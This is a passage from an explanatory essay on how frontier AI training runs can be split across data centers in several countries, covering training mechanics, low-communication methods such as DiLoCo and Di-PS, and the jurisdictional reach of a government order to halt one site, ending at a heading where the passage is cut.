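# Frontier AI training runs spread across data centers in several countries, and what one country's halt order does to them

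## One training run in several countries

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. For the largest models, it uses many thousands of specialised chips for months. Companies used to keep all of those chips in a single data center, but some now spread a run over several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers. The method does not require the sites to be in the same country.

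Governments may want to stop a training run before it ends. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites proposals, including one from a United Nations advisory body, to preserve the option of shutting a model down in case it pursues aims its makers did not intend or people misuse it. A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, whatever its legal basis. When a run spans several countries, a halt order raises three questions: whether halting one site stops the whole run, whether the other sites can finish the model if it does not, and whose order governs the saved copies of the partly trained model, which may be stored in every country involved.

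### What happens in a training step

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Training changes only the weights.

In the opening phase, pre-training, the chips take in a batch of text. For each position in the text the model produces a prediction of the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. This is the forward pass. The training program then compares the predictions with the tokens that really come next, boils the error down to one number, and works backward through the model to compute how a small change in each weight would alter that number. This backward pass yields the gradient, which is in effect a direction in which to move all the weights at once. In its simplest form the update is

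w_new = w_old − η × g

where w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for a small step size. (The minus sign is there because g, by convention, points toward larger error.) Then the next batch comes in, and the cycle repeats. When many chips share the work, they also have to keep their copies of the model in agreement: in the lay account of Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article from a publication on AI policy, the chips make a small improvement to the weights and then sync it with the other chips.

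Most training programs keep running statistics for every weight, typically an average of its recent gradients and an average of their squares, and use these to smooth and scale each change rather than applying the raw gradient. These statistics make up the optimizer state. A developer who lost them could still continue from the weights alone, but training would probably be less stable at first, while the statistics built up again.

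A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, usually with the optimizer state and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Developers save checkpoints regularly because chips fail, and they can't restart a months-long run from zero each time. If a halt order cuts the power at a site, it therefore destroys at most the work since the last save. Anyone with a checkpoint, the training program, the data and enough chips can in principle resume the run elsewhere.

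After pre-training, developers train the model further, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model generates many attempts at a task, a reward function scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kryś and colleagues explain that pre-training pairs every forward pass with a backward pass, while in reinforcement learning the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1000 to 1. A site can therefore spend all its time generating attempts and send back only the attempts and their scores, without computing a gradient. It can also use modest hardware. By their account, a single Apple machine with 512 gigabytes of memory is enough to run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

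This arrangement both helps and hinders a government trying to stop a run. A site that only generates attempts is easier for the developer to replace than one that computes gradients in step with the others. But it needs the weights to generate them, so spreading the work this way also spreads copies of the model. How far developers will take this approach is unclear. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that reinforcement learning was less well understood than pre-training and that any forecast about it was highly uncertain.

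### Distributed and decentralized training

Writers on AI policy use "distributed" and "decentralized" almost interchangeably, but the two words can describe very different situations for someone carrying out a halt order. "Distributed training" used to mean training on more than one chip. Every frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) now needs a great many chips, so the old meaning no longer distinguishes one frontier training run from another. Kryś and colleagues propose reusing the term for training across physically distant pools of computing, coordinated by a central entity. In their terms, decentralized training uses pools contributed by a community and has no central coordinator.

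They sort the possibilities by the number of places and the number of contributing parties. Their example of one party in one place is xAI's Grok 3, and their example of one party in many places is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For many parties in many places, they use INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model that its contributors trained over the internet. They treat the fourth combination, many parties bringing their chips to one location, as hypothetical.

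Not everyone uses this vocabulary. Transformer applies "decentralized" to any training split among servers or data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes training across a single company's linked giant data centers from training over the internet, but calls both decentralized. When a writer claims that decentralized training is impossible to shut down, it is worth checking which of the two they mean.

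This section uses "distributed training" in the sense of Kryś and colleagues. One company, the developer, designs the run, controls the resulting model, and can start or stop the work at every site. A government that wants to end the run at least knows which company to address. There are few such companies. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers able to deliver the computing for a frontier model, even if it is spread across several locations.

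Decentralized training could leave a halt order with no one to address. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines organise the work among themselves, and if one fails the others reorganise and continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this as the "no off-switch problem", meaning that a regulator has no single point of control. The same paper calls the assumption that frontier training happens in centralized, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". That seems right about "centralized", but a distributed run weakens the assumption much less than a peer-to-peer one does, because its sites are still very large buildings with known owners. The two kinds of training are also not entirely distinct. Kryś and colleagues observed in 2025 that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralized. Most networks keep either a server that merges everyone's updates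 or an organisation that tells each machine what to do, and a halt order could target either.

### Making rules and enforcing them

A training run distributed across several countries involves several governments and often more than one company. The host state is the country where a site is located. The home state is the country where the developer is incorporated and managed. The operator is the company that runs a site, which may be the developer or a separate firm that rents out computing power.

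A state's jurisdiction, its legal authority over people, things and events, determines what it may do about the run. International lawyers split this authority into parts. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a report by European and Chinese scholars, defines prescriptive jurisdiction as the power to make binding rules and enforcement jurisdiction as the power to compel people to obey them through police, prosecutors and courts. A state's rules may apply beyond its borders, but it normally cannot enforce them in another state without that state's consent.

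The classic authority for this split is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, eight Turkish nationals had died, and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The court disagreed, holding that states had wide freedom to apply their laws, within their own territory, to events elsewhere. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

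Only half of this has survived intact. Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), in *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, write as reporters for the jurisdictional part of an influential American restatement of foreign relations law. They find that enforcement "remains strictly territorial", but that a state making rules now needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. The connection may be

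- territory
- substantial effects inside the territory
- the nationality of the person the state regulates
- the nationality of the victim
- a threat to the state's vital interests
- one of the few matters over which every state has jurisdiction

Some of these connections are less secure than others. Van Benthem and colleagues point out that states developed the effects principle mostly in economic fields such as antitrust, that some lawyers question its use elsewhere, and that nobody has settled how large an effect must be for the principle to apply.

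The host state's position is the simplest because the site is on its territory. It can forbid the training and send someone to switch off the machines. The home state's position is less obvious but possibly stronger. It can regulate what the developer does abroad on the basis of the developer's nationality, and it can enforce those rules at home against the developer's headquarters, managers and bank accounts. If the developer complies by sending a stop command to its foreign sites, the order takes effect in another country without any official crossing the border.

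A host state that wants to halt sites in *other* countries has the hardest task. It would probably have to base its claim on effects within its territory or on its vital interests, and even if it won the argument, it could seize only what the developer or operator keeps within its reach. Its courts might still hear a case and give judgment. But Dodge and colleagues note that when courts claim cases on grounds that other countries consider excessive, those countries decline to recognise the judgment rather than protest that the claim breaks international law.

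Van Benthem and colleagues describe how cloud services split data processing among servers in several countries, so that a regulator can hardly tell where any of it takes place. This familiar problem in internet law matters less for training runs, because a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is not hard to locate. The problem still applies to checkpoints, because they are only files.

### Site orders, company orders and model orders

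Halt orders differ in what they cover. A site order forbids training in a particular building or on a particular campus. A company order requires a developer to stop training wherever its chips are. A model order applies to a named model wherever anyone holds a copy. One order could combine these types, and the wording of a real order may leave its type open to dispute.

Governments already restrict the construction and power supply of data centers, though not to halt training. Reuters' *Factbox-Authorities restricting data centres amid AI boom* lists a one-year moratorium in New York State on building data centers of 50 megawatts or more, and a ban in Amsterdam on new or expanded ones until at least 2030. Around Dublin, the grid operator in effect refused new connections from 2021 until December 2025. A site order, as meant here, would go further and stop a computation already running in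 a finished building.

The closest recent model for a halt order came from the United States in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the text, so public knowledge of its terms rests largely on Anthropic's description. The restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), and the department withdrew it on June 30, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced it.

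This order concerned the use of finished models, not training, so it is a precedent for the form of an order but not for halting a training run. Two of its features still apply to a halt. First, the order named models, but it worked because one company could switch off access to them. Had several unconnected companies held copies, the government would have needed power over each of them. Second, the order required Anthropic only to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A developer that receives an order against one site might likewise pause the whole run out of caution.

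### The example of states A, B and C

The training run, developer and halt order in the following case are fictional. The case is used to test each technical and legal point on the same facts.

A developer whose home state is A is training a 1-trillion-parameter model at three sites. The site in A supplies 50% of the computing, the site in B 30% and the site in C 20%. The developer has planned the run for 100 days, within the two to nine months that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed for large runs. On day 40, state B orders a halt.

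If the work has gone at an even pace, 40% of the planned computing is complete by then. The site in B has done 12 percentage points of that and was due to do another 18 over the remaining 60 days. State A is both the home state and a host state, while B and C are only host states.

What B's order covers depends on its type. A site order covers only the building in B. A company order also requires the developer to stop in A and C, although the developer is not B's company and those sites are outside B. A model order applies to every copy of the day-40 weights, including any on disks in A and C. Under all three types, B's officials can physically enter only the site in B. Beyond that, B's leverage depends on what the developer has to lose there. If the developer owns the site, it has a very expensive building within reach of B's courts, but if it rents computing from another operator, it may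 have little more than a contract.

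## How the work is divided and kept in step between distant sites

Whether state B's order stops the whole run depends on what the site in B was doing for the other two. The developer can divide the work in several ways, which differ in how much of the model each site holds, what the sites send one another, and how often they send it.

### What each site holds and what it sends

In data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model. The training program gives each site a different part of the batch, each site computes a gradient from its part, and the sites average their gradients before changing any weights. The copies start identical and receive the same update, so they stay identical. If the run over A, B and C uses 20 million tokens per step, the program would give 10 million to A, 6 million to B and 4 million to C, in proportion to their computing power, so that all three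 finish at about the same time. The links between the sites carry one number per weight at every step. They don't have to carry the training text, because each site can store its own share.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself. A large language model is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. The developer could put the bottom half in A, the next 30% in B and the top 20% in C. During the forward pass, A sends its intermediate results, called activations, to B, and B sends its own to C. During the backward pass, gradients for those activations travel the other way. No site has the whole model, so none can finish a step alone. The program cuts each batch into microbatches and feeds them through one after another, as on an assembly line, so that C doesn't have to wait for A and B to process the entire batch. Some idle gaps, called bubbles, remain.

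A pipeline does not necessarily send much less data. A model of this size could plausibly have activations of 20,000 numbers per token, at 2 bytes each. A step of 20 million tokens would then send 0.8 terabytes (TB) from each site to the next, and the same amount back.

Developers usually combine these methods with sharding, which splits the stored weights, gradients and optimizer state so that no single chip holds all of them. Before a chip computes a layer, it fetches the missing pieces from other chips, and it discards them afterwards. If the developer spreads the pieces over all three sites, each site stores only a fraction of the model, but the whole model passes through every site during each step. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and Harvard, reports that Meta shards models across its own buildings. A hybrid arrangement keeps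 a complete set of pieces within each site and sends only gradients between sites.

Two finer ways of dividing the work, tensor parallelism and expert parallelism, are poorly suited to long links. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers among chips. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. Both methods need so much communication that Meta confines them to a single zone within a building.

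Reinforcement learning allows a much looser division, because one site, the trainer, can update the model while other sites only generate attempts for it. A generating site needs no optimizer state, and it sends the trainer far less data than it receives in new weights. A billion tokens of attempts take up about 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token, while one copy of the example's weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Sending that copy once an hour requires about 4.4 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to each generating site. The generating sites can keep working with slightly old weights while they wait for new ones, though their attempts then come from an older version of the model than the one being trained. If A were the trainer and B and C only generated attempts, B's order would take away some of the run's attempts but no part of the model.

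### The bandwidth a synchronous run needs

The rest of this section concerns pre-training, where the links matter most. The example model has 1 trillion weights, so a gradient at 2 bytes per weight comes to 2 TB. A common way to average gradients is the ring all-reduce. The sites form a ring and cut their gradients into as many pieces as there are sites. Each site passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on, until every piece has a complete total somewhere in the ring. The totals then travel round the ring until every site has all of them. With N sites and a gradient of size G, each site sends

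2 × (N − 1)/N × G

which for three sites is 2 × 2/3 × 2 TB, or about 2.7 TB. Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, a paper from Microsoft Research, use the same formula.

If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange has to keep up, each site must continuously send about 2.1 terabits per second and receive as much. According to Palak and colleagues, most wide-area links between data centers carry between a few hundred gigabits and a few terabits per second. The example run would therefore fill one of the faster links or need several slower ones. A company that spends billions on each site might well pay for that, but new fiber, especially undersea cable, can take years to lay.

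The obvious remedy is to exchange less often. The table keeps the 10-second step and the 2.7 TB exchange and changes only the interval.

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Average rate each site must send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 2,130 Gb/s |
| 30 | 5 minutes | 71 Gb/s |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 21 Gb/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 4.3 Gb/s |

A fairly ordinary commercial connection can provide the last figure, 4.3 Gb/s, but that is an average, and it is enough only if the sites can keep training during the exchange. If they stop, a link of that speed needs 83 minutes to carry the 2.7 TB, and the chips are idle half the time. With a 100 Gb/s link, the pause lasts about three and a half minutes, and the chips are idle 4% of the time.

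### What distance adds

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the sites in the example are 5,000 kilometers apart, a signal takes at least 25 milliseconds to get from one to the next. A ring all-reduce over three sites needs four transfers in succession, so distance adds at least 100 milliseconds, or only 1% of a 10-second step.

In practice the delay is longer than this, partly because training programs rarely do the whole exchange at once. In one configuration that Li and colleagues simulated, each step included 62 exchanges. With two 25-millisecond transfers per exchange, these would add 3.1 seconds to a step if the chips had to wait for them. Programs avoid most of this delay by running the exchange for one layer while the chips compute the gradient for the next.

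Delay also slows data transfer, because a sender can have only a limited amount of data in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgment. Palak and colleagues measured 1,220 megabits per second on a single connection with a delay of 10 milliseconds and only 293 with a delay of 40. They then trained small models on six chips, two in each of three data centers, with artificial delays between the centers. At 40 milliseconds, data-parallel training took more than 15 times as long as it did within one data center, and communication took over 90% of the time. Pipeline training slowed down less, but it also spent around 90% of its time on communication.

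Much of the slowdown in these figures came from a software default, so they are a weaker case against training across borders than they look. PyTorch, the training software, opened only one connection between each pair of machines. When Palak and colleagues opened several, the rate rose to 5 Gb/s. Their system, Atlas, also makes parallel pipelines take turns on the link instead of using it in no set order. They report training up to 17 times faster than with earlier schedulers, though taking turns accounts for a factor of at most 1.82. Atlas can also leave out a site that would slow the run, such as one with 10 chips when another has 1,000.

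Long links also lose more data, and every loss adds at least one round trip. Li and colleagues simulated an increase in delay from 0.05 to 1 millisecond. With no packet loss, steps took 7% longer with data parallelism between buildings and 10% longer with a pipeline between them. When the network lost one packet in 5,000, steps took 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with a pipeline. Loss slows a pipeline more because the chips at the next site have nothing to work on until the missing activations arrive.

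### Which division is faster

Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings since it pre-trained Llama 4. It uses data parallelism between buildings and pipeline parallelism between the zones inside each building. Earlier work on widely separated sites, including Atlas, mostly favored pipeline parallelism on the long links. Li and colleagues studied when each choice is better, using a test network at Meta, a smaller research cluster and simulations of the 100,000-chip job.

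Their answer depends on how much data each method sends. A pipeline sends more data as the number of microbatches grows, since every microbatch has to cross the link in both directions. Data parallelism sends more as the number of weights grows, regardless of the number of microbatches. For a conventional (dense) model of 17 billion parameters with a large batch, data parallelism between buildings was 28% faster when the chips could in principle send 16 times as much data as the links could carry. With a small enough batch, the pipeline was faster. The pipeline was also 49% faster for a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts on an equally congested link, because each extra expert adds weights whose gradients the sites must exchange, while the activations stay the same size.

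If the developer divides the model by layers between sites, each site holds layers that the others lack, so removing state B's site leaves a gap in the middle of the model. If each site holds a full copy instead, two full copies remain after B's is removed. Full copies would survive B's halt order better, but the developer gives up more speed by choosing them when the link is more congested or the model has more experts.

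Li and colleagues also built ScaleAcross Explorer, an optimizer that searches for the fastest combination of these choices. In their headline result, it cut the time per step by 64.62% compared with Meta's production settings, making training 2.83 times as fast. That result comes from a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 chips with a heavily congested link, conditions that the production settings suited poorly. In the simulation of the 100,000-chip job, where engineers had already chosen well, the optimizer saved between 1% and 8%, with the least saved at the longest delay.

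The distances are also short compared with those in the example. In the test of the optimizer on Meta's network, the two clusters were 10 kilometers apart, and the longest delay in the paper's simulations was 2 milliseconds, equivalent to about 400 kilometers of fiber. That distance could cover sites on either side of a land border, but not three countries thousands of kilometers apart. Li and colleagues also used only what they call lossless methods, which leave the mathematics of training unchanged, while methods for slower links change it.

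### DiLoCo: train alone, then compare

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, adapted the method from federated learning, a family of techniques for training one model on data that stays in many places. The method is a form of data parallelism, so every site holds a whole copy of the model.

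1. All sites start with the same weights, θ_start.
2. Each site trains alone on its own data for H steps, using its ordinary optimizer, and arrives at its own weights, θ_A, θ_B or θ_C.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting ones. For B, the difference is Δ_B = θ_start − θ_B. This is the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their outer gradients: Δ = (Δ_A + Δ_B + Δ_C)/3.
5. A further optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats Δ as a gradient and applies it to θ_start. The result is the new common set of weights, and the next round begins.

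Take a single weight that starts the round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 in A, 0.94 in B and 0.86 in C. The differences are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.14, and their average is 0.10. If the outer optimizer merely subtracted this average, the new weight would be 0.90, which is the plain average of the three sites' results. Douillard and colleagues got better models by adding momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. In the version they chose, Nesterov momentum, the update is

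v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_start − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

where v is the accumulated movement, μ sets how much of it survives from one round to the next (often 0.9), and η is the outer step size. A weight that the sites keep pushing in the same direction therefore moves further than the latest average alone would take it.

The plain average gives all three sites equal influence, as in the published experiments, where every site processed the same amount of data. In the example, A does half the computing and C a fifth, so the developer would probably weight the average by each site's share. The sites exchange only the differences in model weights, and each site keeps its own inner optimizer state between rounds.

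With H = 500, the example run would make about 864,000 steps in its 100 days but only about 1,700 exchanges, or 17 a day.

Douillard and colleagues tested this interval with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters, which they had first trained the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Longer intervals raised perplexity slightly. It was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

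### Streaming DiLoCo: smaller pieces, sent in the background

DiLoCo lowers the average load on the link but not the peak. At each exchange, all 2.7 TB must be sent at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to address this.

One method cuts the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanges each fragment on its own schedule, so the sites never send the whole model at once. With two fragments and 100 local steps between exchanges of each one (H = 100), the sites would exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. If the example model has 108 layers and each fragment has three, there are 36 fragments. With H = 500, the sites exchange a fragment about every 14 steps, which amounts to 74 gigabytes per site. Sending that within one 10-second step takes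 59 Gb/s, compared with 2,130 Gb/s for the whole model.

They also let the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, the program blends it with the local version, which has changed in the meantime. Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to 10 steps raised the final loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2%, and they advise no more than five. In the example, five steps take 50 seconds, which would lower the required rate to 12 Gb/s. Finally, they rounded each number in the outer gradient to 4 bits before sending it, with no visible loss of quality.

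Together these changes greatly reduce the data the link must carry. In training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, ordinary data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB, compared with 11 TB for Streaming DiLoCo, and the two models ended with the same loss. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required a link of about 300 Gb/s with data parallelism and between 1 and 5 Gb/s with Streaming DiLoCo. The simulation ignored the networks inside each data center, so the real figures would be somewhat less favorable.

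A developer cannot freely choose which of the three changes to adopt. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes tests of the background exchange without the fragments, on models of 1.5 billion parameters. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the streaming paper.

Both versions of DiLoCo require the sites to wait for one another. Each round's average includes a contribution from every site, and the published algorithms explicitly wait for it. Under plain DiLoCo, a site waits as soon as it finishes its local steps, while under the streaming version it trains for a few more steps first. If the site in C ran 10% slower than planned, A and B would stand idle for about eight minutes in every round of 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues showed that two sites can receive the same update a few steps apart without much harm,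 which helps when a site is slightly late but not when it has gone offline. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) aims to remove the wait altogether by using a synchronizer that needs only a quorum of the sites.

### Di-PS: an asynchronous alternative

*Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers in China and Singapore for the networking conference NSDI, has the same aim but puts the common weights and the outer optimizer on a central parameter server, in practice a group of ordinary servers that each handle some of the layers. Each site, which the paper calls a cluster, trains alone as in DiLoCo. When it finishes its local steps, it sends its weights to the server, which waits briefly in case other sites are about to report, merges whatever it has, and returns the new weights to the sites that took part. The other sites keep training without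 interruption.

Asynchronous merging is difficult because a slow cluster sends changes computed from old weights. When Li and colleagues tried a simple asynchronous DiLoCo on four simulated clusters of unequal speed, the 1-billion-parameter model failed to converge, meaning that its error did not settle at a low level. To guard against this, the Di-PS server tracks the normal size of each update and discards any that differ greatly from it, weights each cluster's contribution by the number of tokens behind it, and caps the size of the combined change. With these safeguards, training remained stable even when cluster speeds differed by up to 200%.

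In controlled tests with up to 16 clusters, Di-PS trained between 1.27 and 4.67 times as fast as synchronous DiLoCo. But the clusters were deliberately unequal, and in one set the fastest had about eight times the throughput of the slowest. Among identical clusters, Di-PS was at most 11% faster. The developer in the example can give each site a share of work that suits its size, so asynchronous merging would probably add little speed. Its greater benefit is that a fault in one cluster need not hold up the others.

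Li and colleagues also used Di-PS in a real run, training a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to nine clusters with a little over 10,000 chips. Clusters exchanged weights with the server roughly every two hours. Each exchange, including merging, took about seven minutes for the slowest cluster, and exchanges took up about 6% of the training time overall. The server drops a cluster that misses three regular signals in a row and sends the latest weights to any cluster that joins. If the server fails, the clusters continue with local steps until it restarts.

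Asynchronous training thus makes each training site less important but makes the server's location important. Li and colleagues estimate that the server for their 100-billion-parameter model needs 2 TB of memory. On the same basis, the example model would need about 20 TB. A server of that size is small compared with any of the three sites, and it could be in A, B or C, or in a fourth country that hosts none of the training.

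### The cost in quality, and how far the tests reach

When sites train alone for many steps, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them could produce a worse model than keeping them in sync throughout. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes with both DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism, tuning the settings for each method and giving both the same number of tokens. The DiLoCo sites exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows the difference in loss between the two methods, with a plus sign where DiLoCo was worse.

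| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted that DiLoCo with two copies would be the better method for models above several billion parameters, and their runs at 4 and 10 billion parameters matched the prediction.

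Small percentage differences in loss matter. In the same experiments, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took about 3.4 times as much computing and lowered the loss by 5.4%. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 7% more computing to make up for a loss that is 0.3% worse, and about 27% more for one that is 1.1% worse. A run over three sites falls between the columns for two and four copies, where the penalty at the largest tuned size was close to zero.

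DiLoCo performs well partly because its outer optimizer evidently helps even when the work isn't divided. Charles and colleagues also ran it with a single copy of the model, which saves no communication, and this beat ordinary training at every model size, by 0.4% for the largest. Compared with the single-copy version, training the 2.4-billion-parameter model as two copies made the loss about 0.3% worse, and using four made it 0.6% worse. The gain from the outer optimizer hides this decline.

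Scores on practical tests are less consistent. In the Di-PS experiments, Li and colleagues compared three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 16 unequal clusters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ordinary data parallelism scored 77.1, Di-PS 76.1 and synchronous DiLoCo 73.4. The order was the same on a reading test, with wider gaps, but Di-PS came first on a set of reasoning problems. Training with 16 copies is a much harsher test than training with the example run's three, so these results probably overstate how far the example run's scores would fall.

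The evidence becomes thin well below the example model's 1 trillion parameters. The original DiLoCo tests stopped at 400 million, those of the streaming version at 4 billion, and the direct comparisons in the Di-PS paper at 14 billion. The 100-billion-parameter Di-PS model did well against other companies' models, beating the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on all seven tests that Li and colleagues report. This is evidence that the method works at that size, but nobody trained the same model on the same data at a single site, so the run doesn't show whether the method reduces model quality. The experiments by Charles and colleagues and those on the streaming version used dense models, so they provide little evidence about mixture-of-experts designs.

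The interval of 500 steps is optimistic, because it comes from the smallest of these models and the later tests mostly used 30 to 100 steps. At those intervals, the example run would need an average of 21 to 71 Gb/s from each site before compression. A large company can still lease that much between most countries with good cable connections, so a developer that accepts some risk to quality could probably run the three sites together without building a dedicated network.

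## Which runs have used several sites, and which have crossed a border

Some of the largest AI companies have trained a model at several data centers at once. Smaller groups have trained models over the internet on machines in more than one country, but with about a thousandth as much compute or less. The example run would combine the two, training at frontier scale across three countries.

### Large runs by one company

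According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby data center buildings using data parallelism. Epoch AI doesn't give the number of buildings or the distances between them, but neighboring buildings usually share a power grid and a government, so a single site order could probably cover them all. The distances are also unclear for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues class it as a run by one party in many places, which could mean clusters on adjoining plots or at opposite ends of a country.

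Nvidia has tested a much longer link, using data parallelism to train the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 340B between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Paris and Berlin are closer together than that, so distance alone doesn't confine such a run to one country. But this was a test of the method, which is weaker evidence than a company relying on the link for months to make a product. Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States.

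Microsoft is building a network to link AI data centers in different regions of its Azure cloud for large-scale distributed training, but it has not yet described the runs that will use it. Its Fairwater sites include one in Wisconsin and one in Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft plans for the Wisconsin site to draw several gigawatts.

None of these accounts describes a run with sites in more than one country. They show that large companies can split a run across sites and that at least one has tried it over a distance that could cross a border. A frontier run across several countries is therefore a future possibility, and the example of A, B and C is hypothetical.

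### Runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1 is the clearest case of a training run that crossed borders. The company Prime Intellect organized it in 2024, using machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The contributors used DiLoCo, taking 100 local training steps between exchanges, and rounded each number they exchanged to 8 bits. Epoch AI reports that the machines alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronizing, so synchronizing took about 16% of the time.

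Other groups have since trained models in similar ways, including Nous Research, which trained Consilience 40B. Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model by splitting it between machines, which lets people with small chips take part, and compressed the activations the machines exchange by up to 100 times. The largest of these models by parameter count is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI was still training in December 2025 on a network called Templar. Its method combines DiLoCo with heavy compression and sends only part of each update. Epoch AI doesn't say where Templar's machines are, but a network that recruits over the internet can easily include machines in several countries.

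Prime Intellect also used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines generated the model's attempts at tasks, which took four times as much computing as updating the weights. The company then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

All of these runs are small by frontier standards. Researchers measure the computing in a run by counting arithmetic operations, and for an ordinary dense model the total is about

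6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

By this calculation, INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run when it made the comparison, which is roughly 8,000 times as many. Epoch AI describes the gap as about 1,000-fold, which fits the largest internet run it had measured rather than INTELLECT-1.

The example run would process about 17 trillion tokens in its 100 days. If its model is dense, the run would need about 10²⁶ operations, about 1,700 times as many as INTELLECT-1. The same work would take more than three and a half years at the late-2025 speed of Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found.

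### How far internet training can grow

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts the trends will hold, because the networks would have to find enough chips.

Epoch AI estimates how large training networks could become by looking at two earlier projects. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A training network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the computation used to train models of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money would buy roughly a one-gigawatt data center, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.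 Epoch AI concludes from these figures that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger than they were in 2025.

The upper figure is six times the size of Grok 4, but at 5-fold growth a year, frontier runs would pass it a little over a year after Grok 4. The Bitcoin comparison is also optimistic, because miners receive a reward they can sell at once, and it isn't clear that a training run could pay its contributors as dependably.

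DiLoCo also becomes less efficient as a network trains more copies of the model. Epoch AI calculates from experiments by Charles and colleagues that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 copies, an equally good model would need about six times the computing. Nobody has tested DiLoCo near that scale, so the sixfold figure is only a rough guide.

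Epoch AI therefore expects internet runs to stay behind the frontier for the rest of this decade. These runs still matter for regulation because a government that watches only large data centers will miss them, and the models they produce will keep getting bigger. But if a frontier run crosses a border, it will more likely be because a large company has linked very large sites.

### A design for 23 sites

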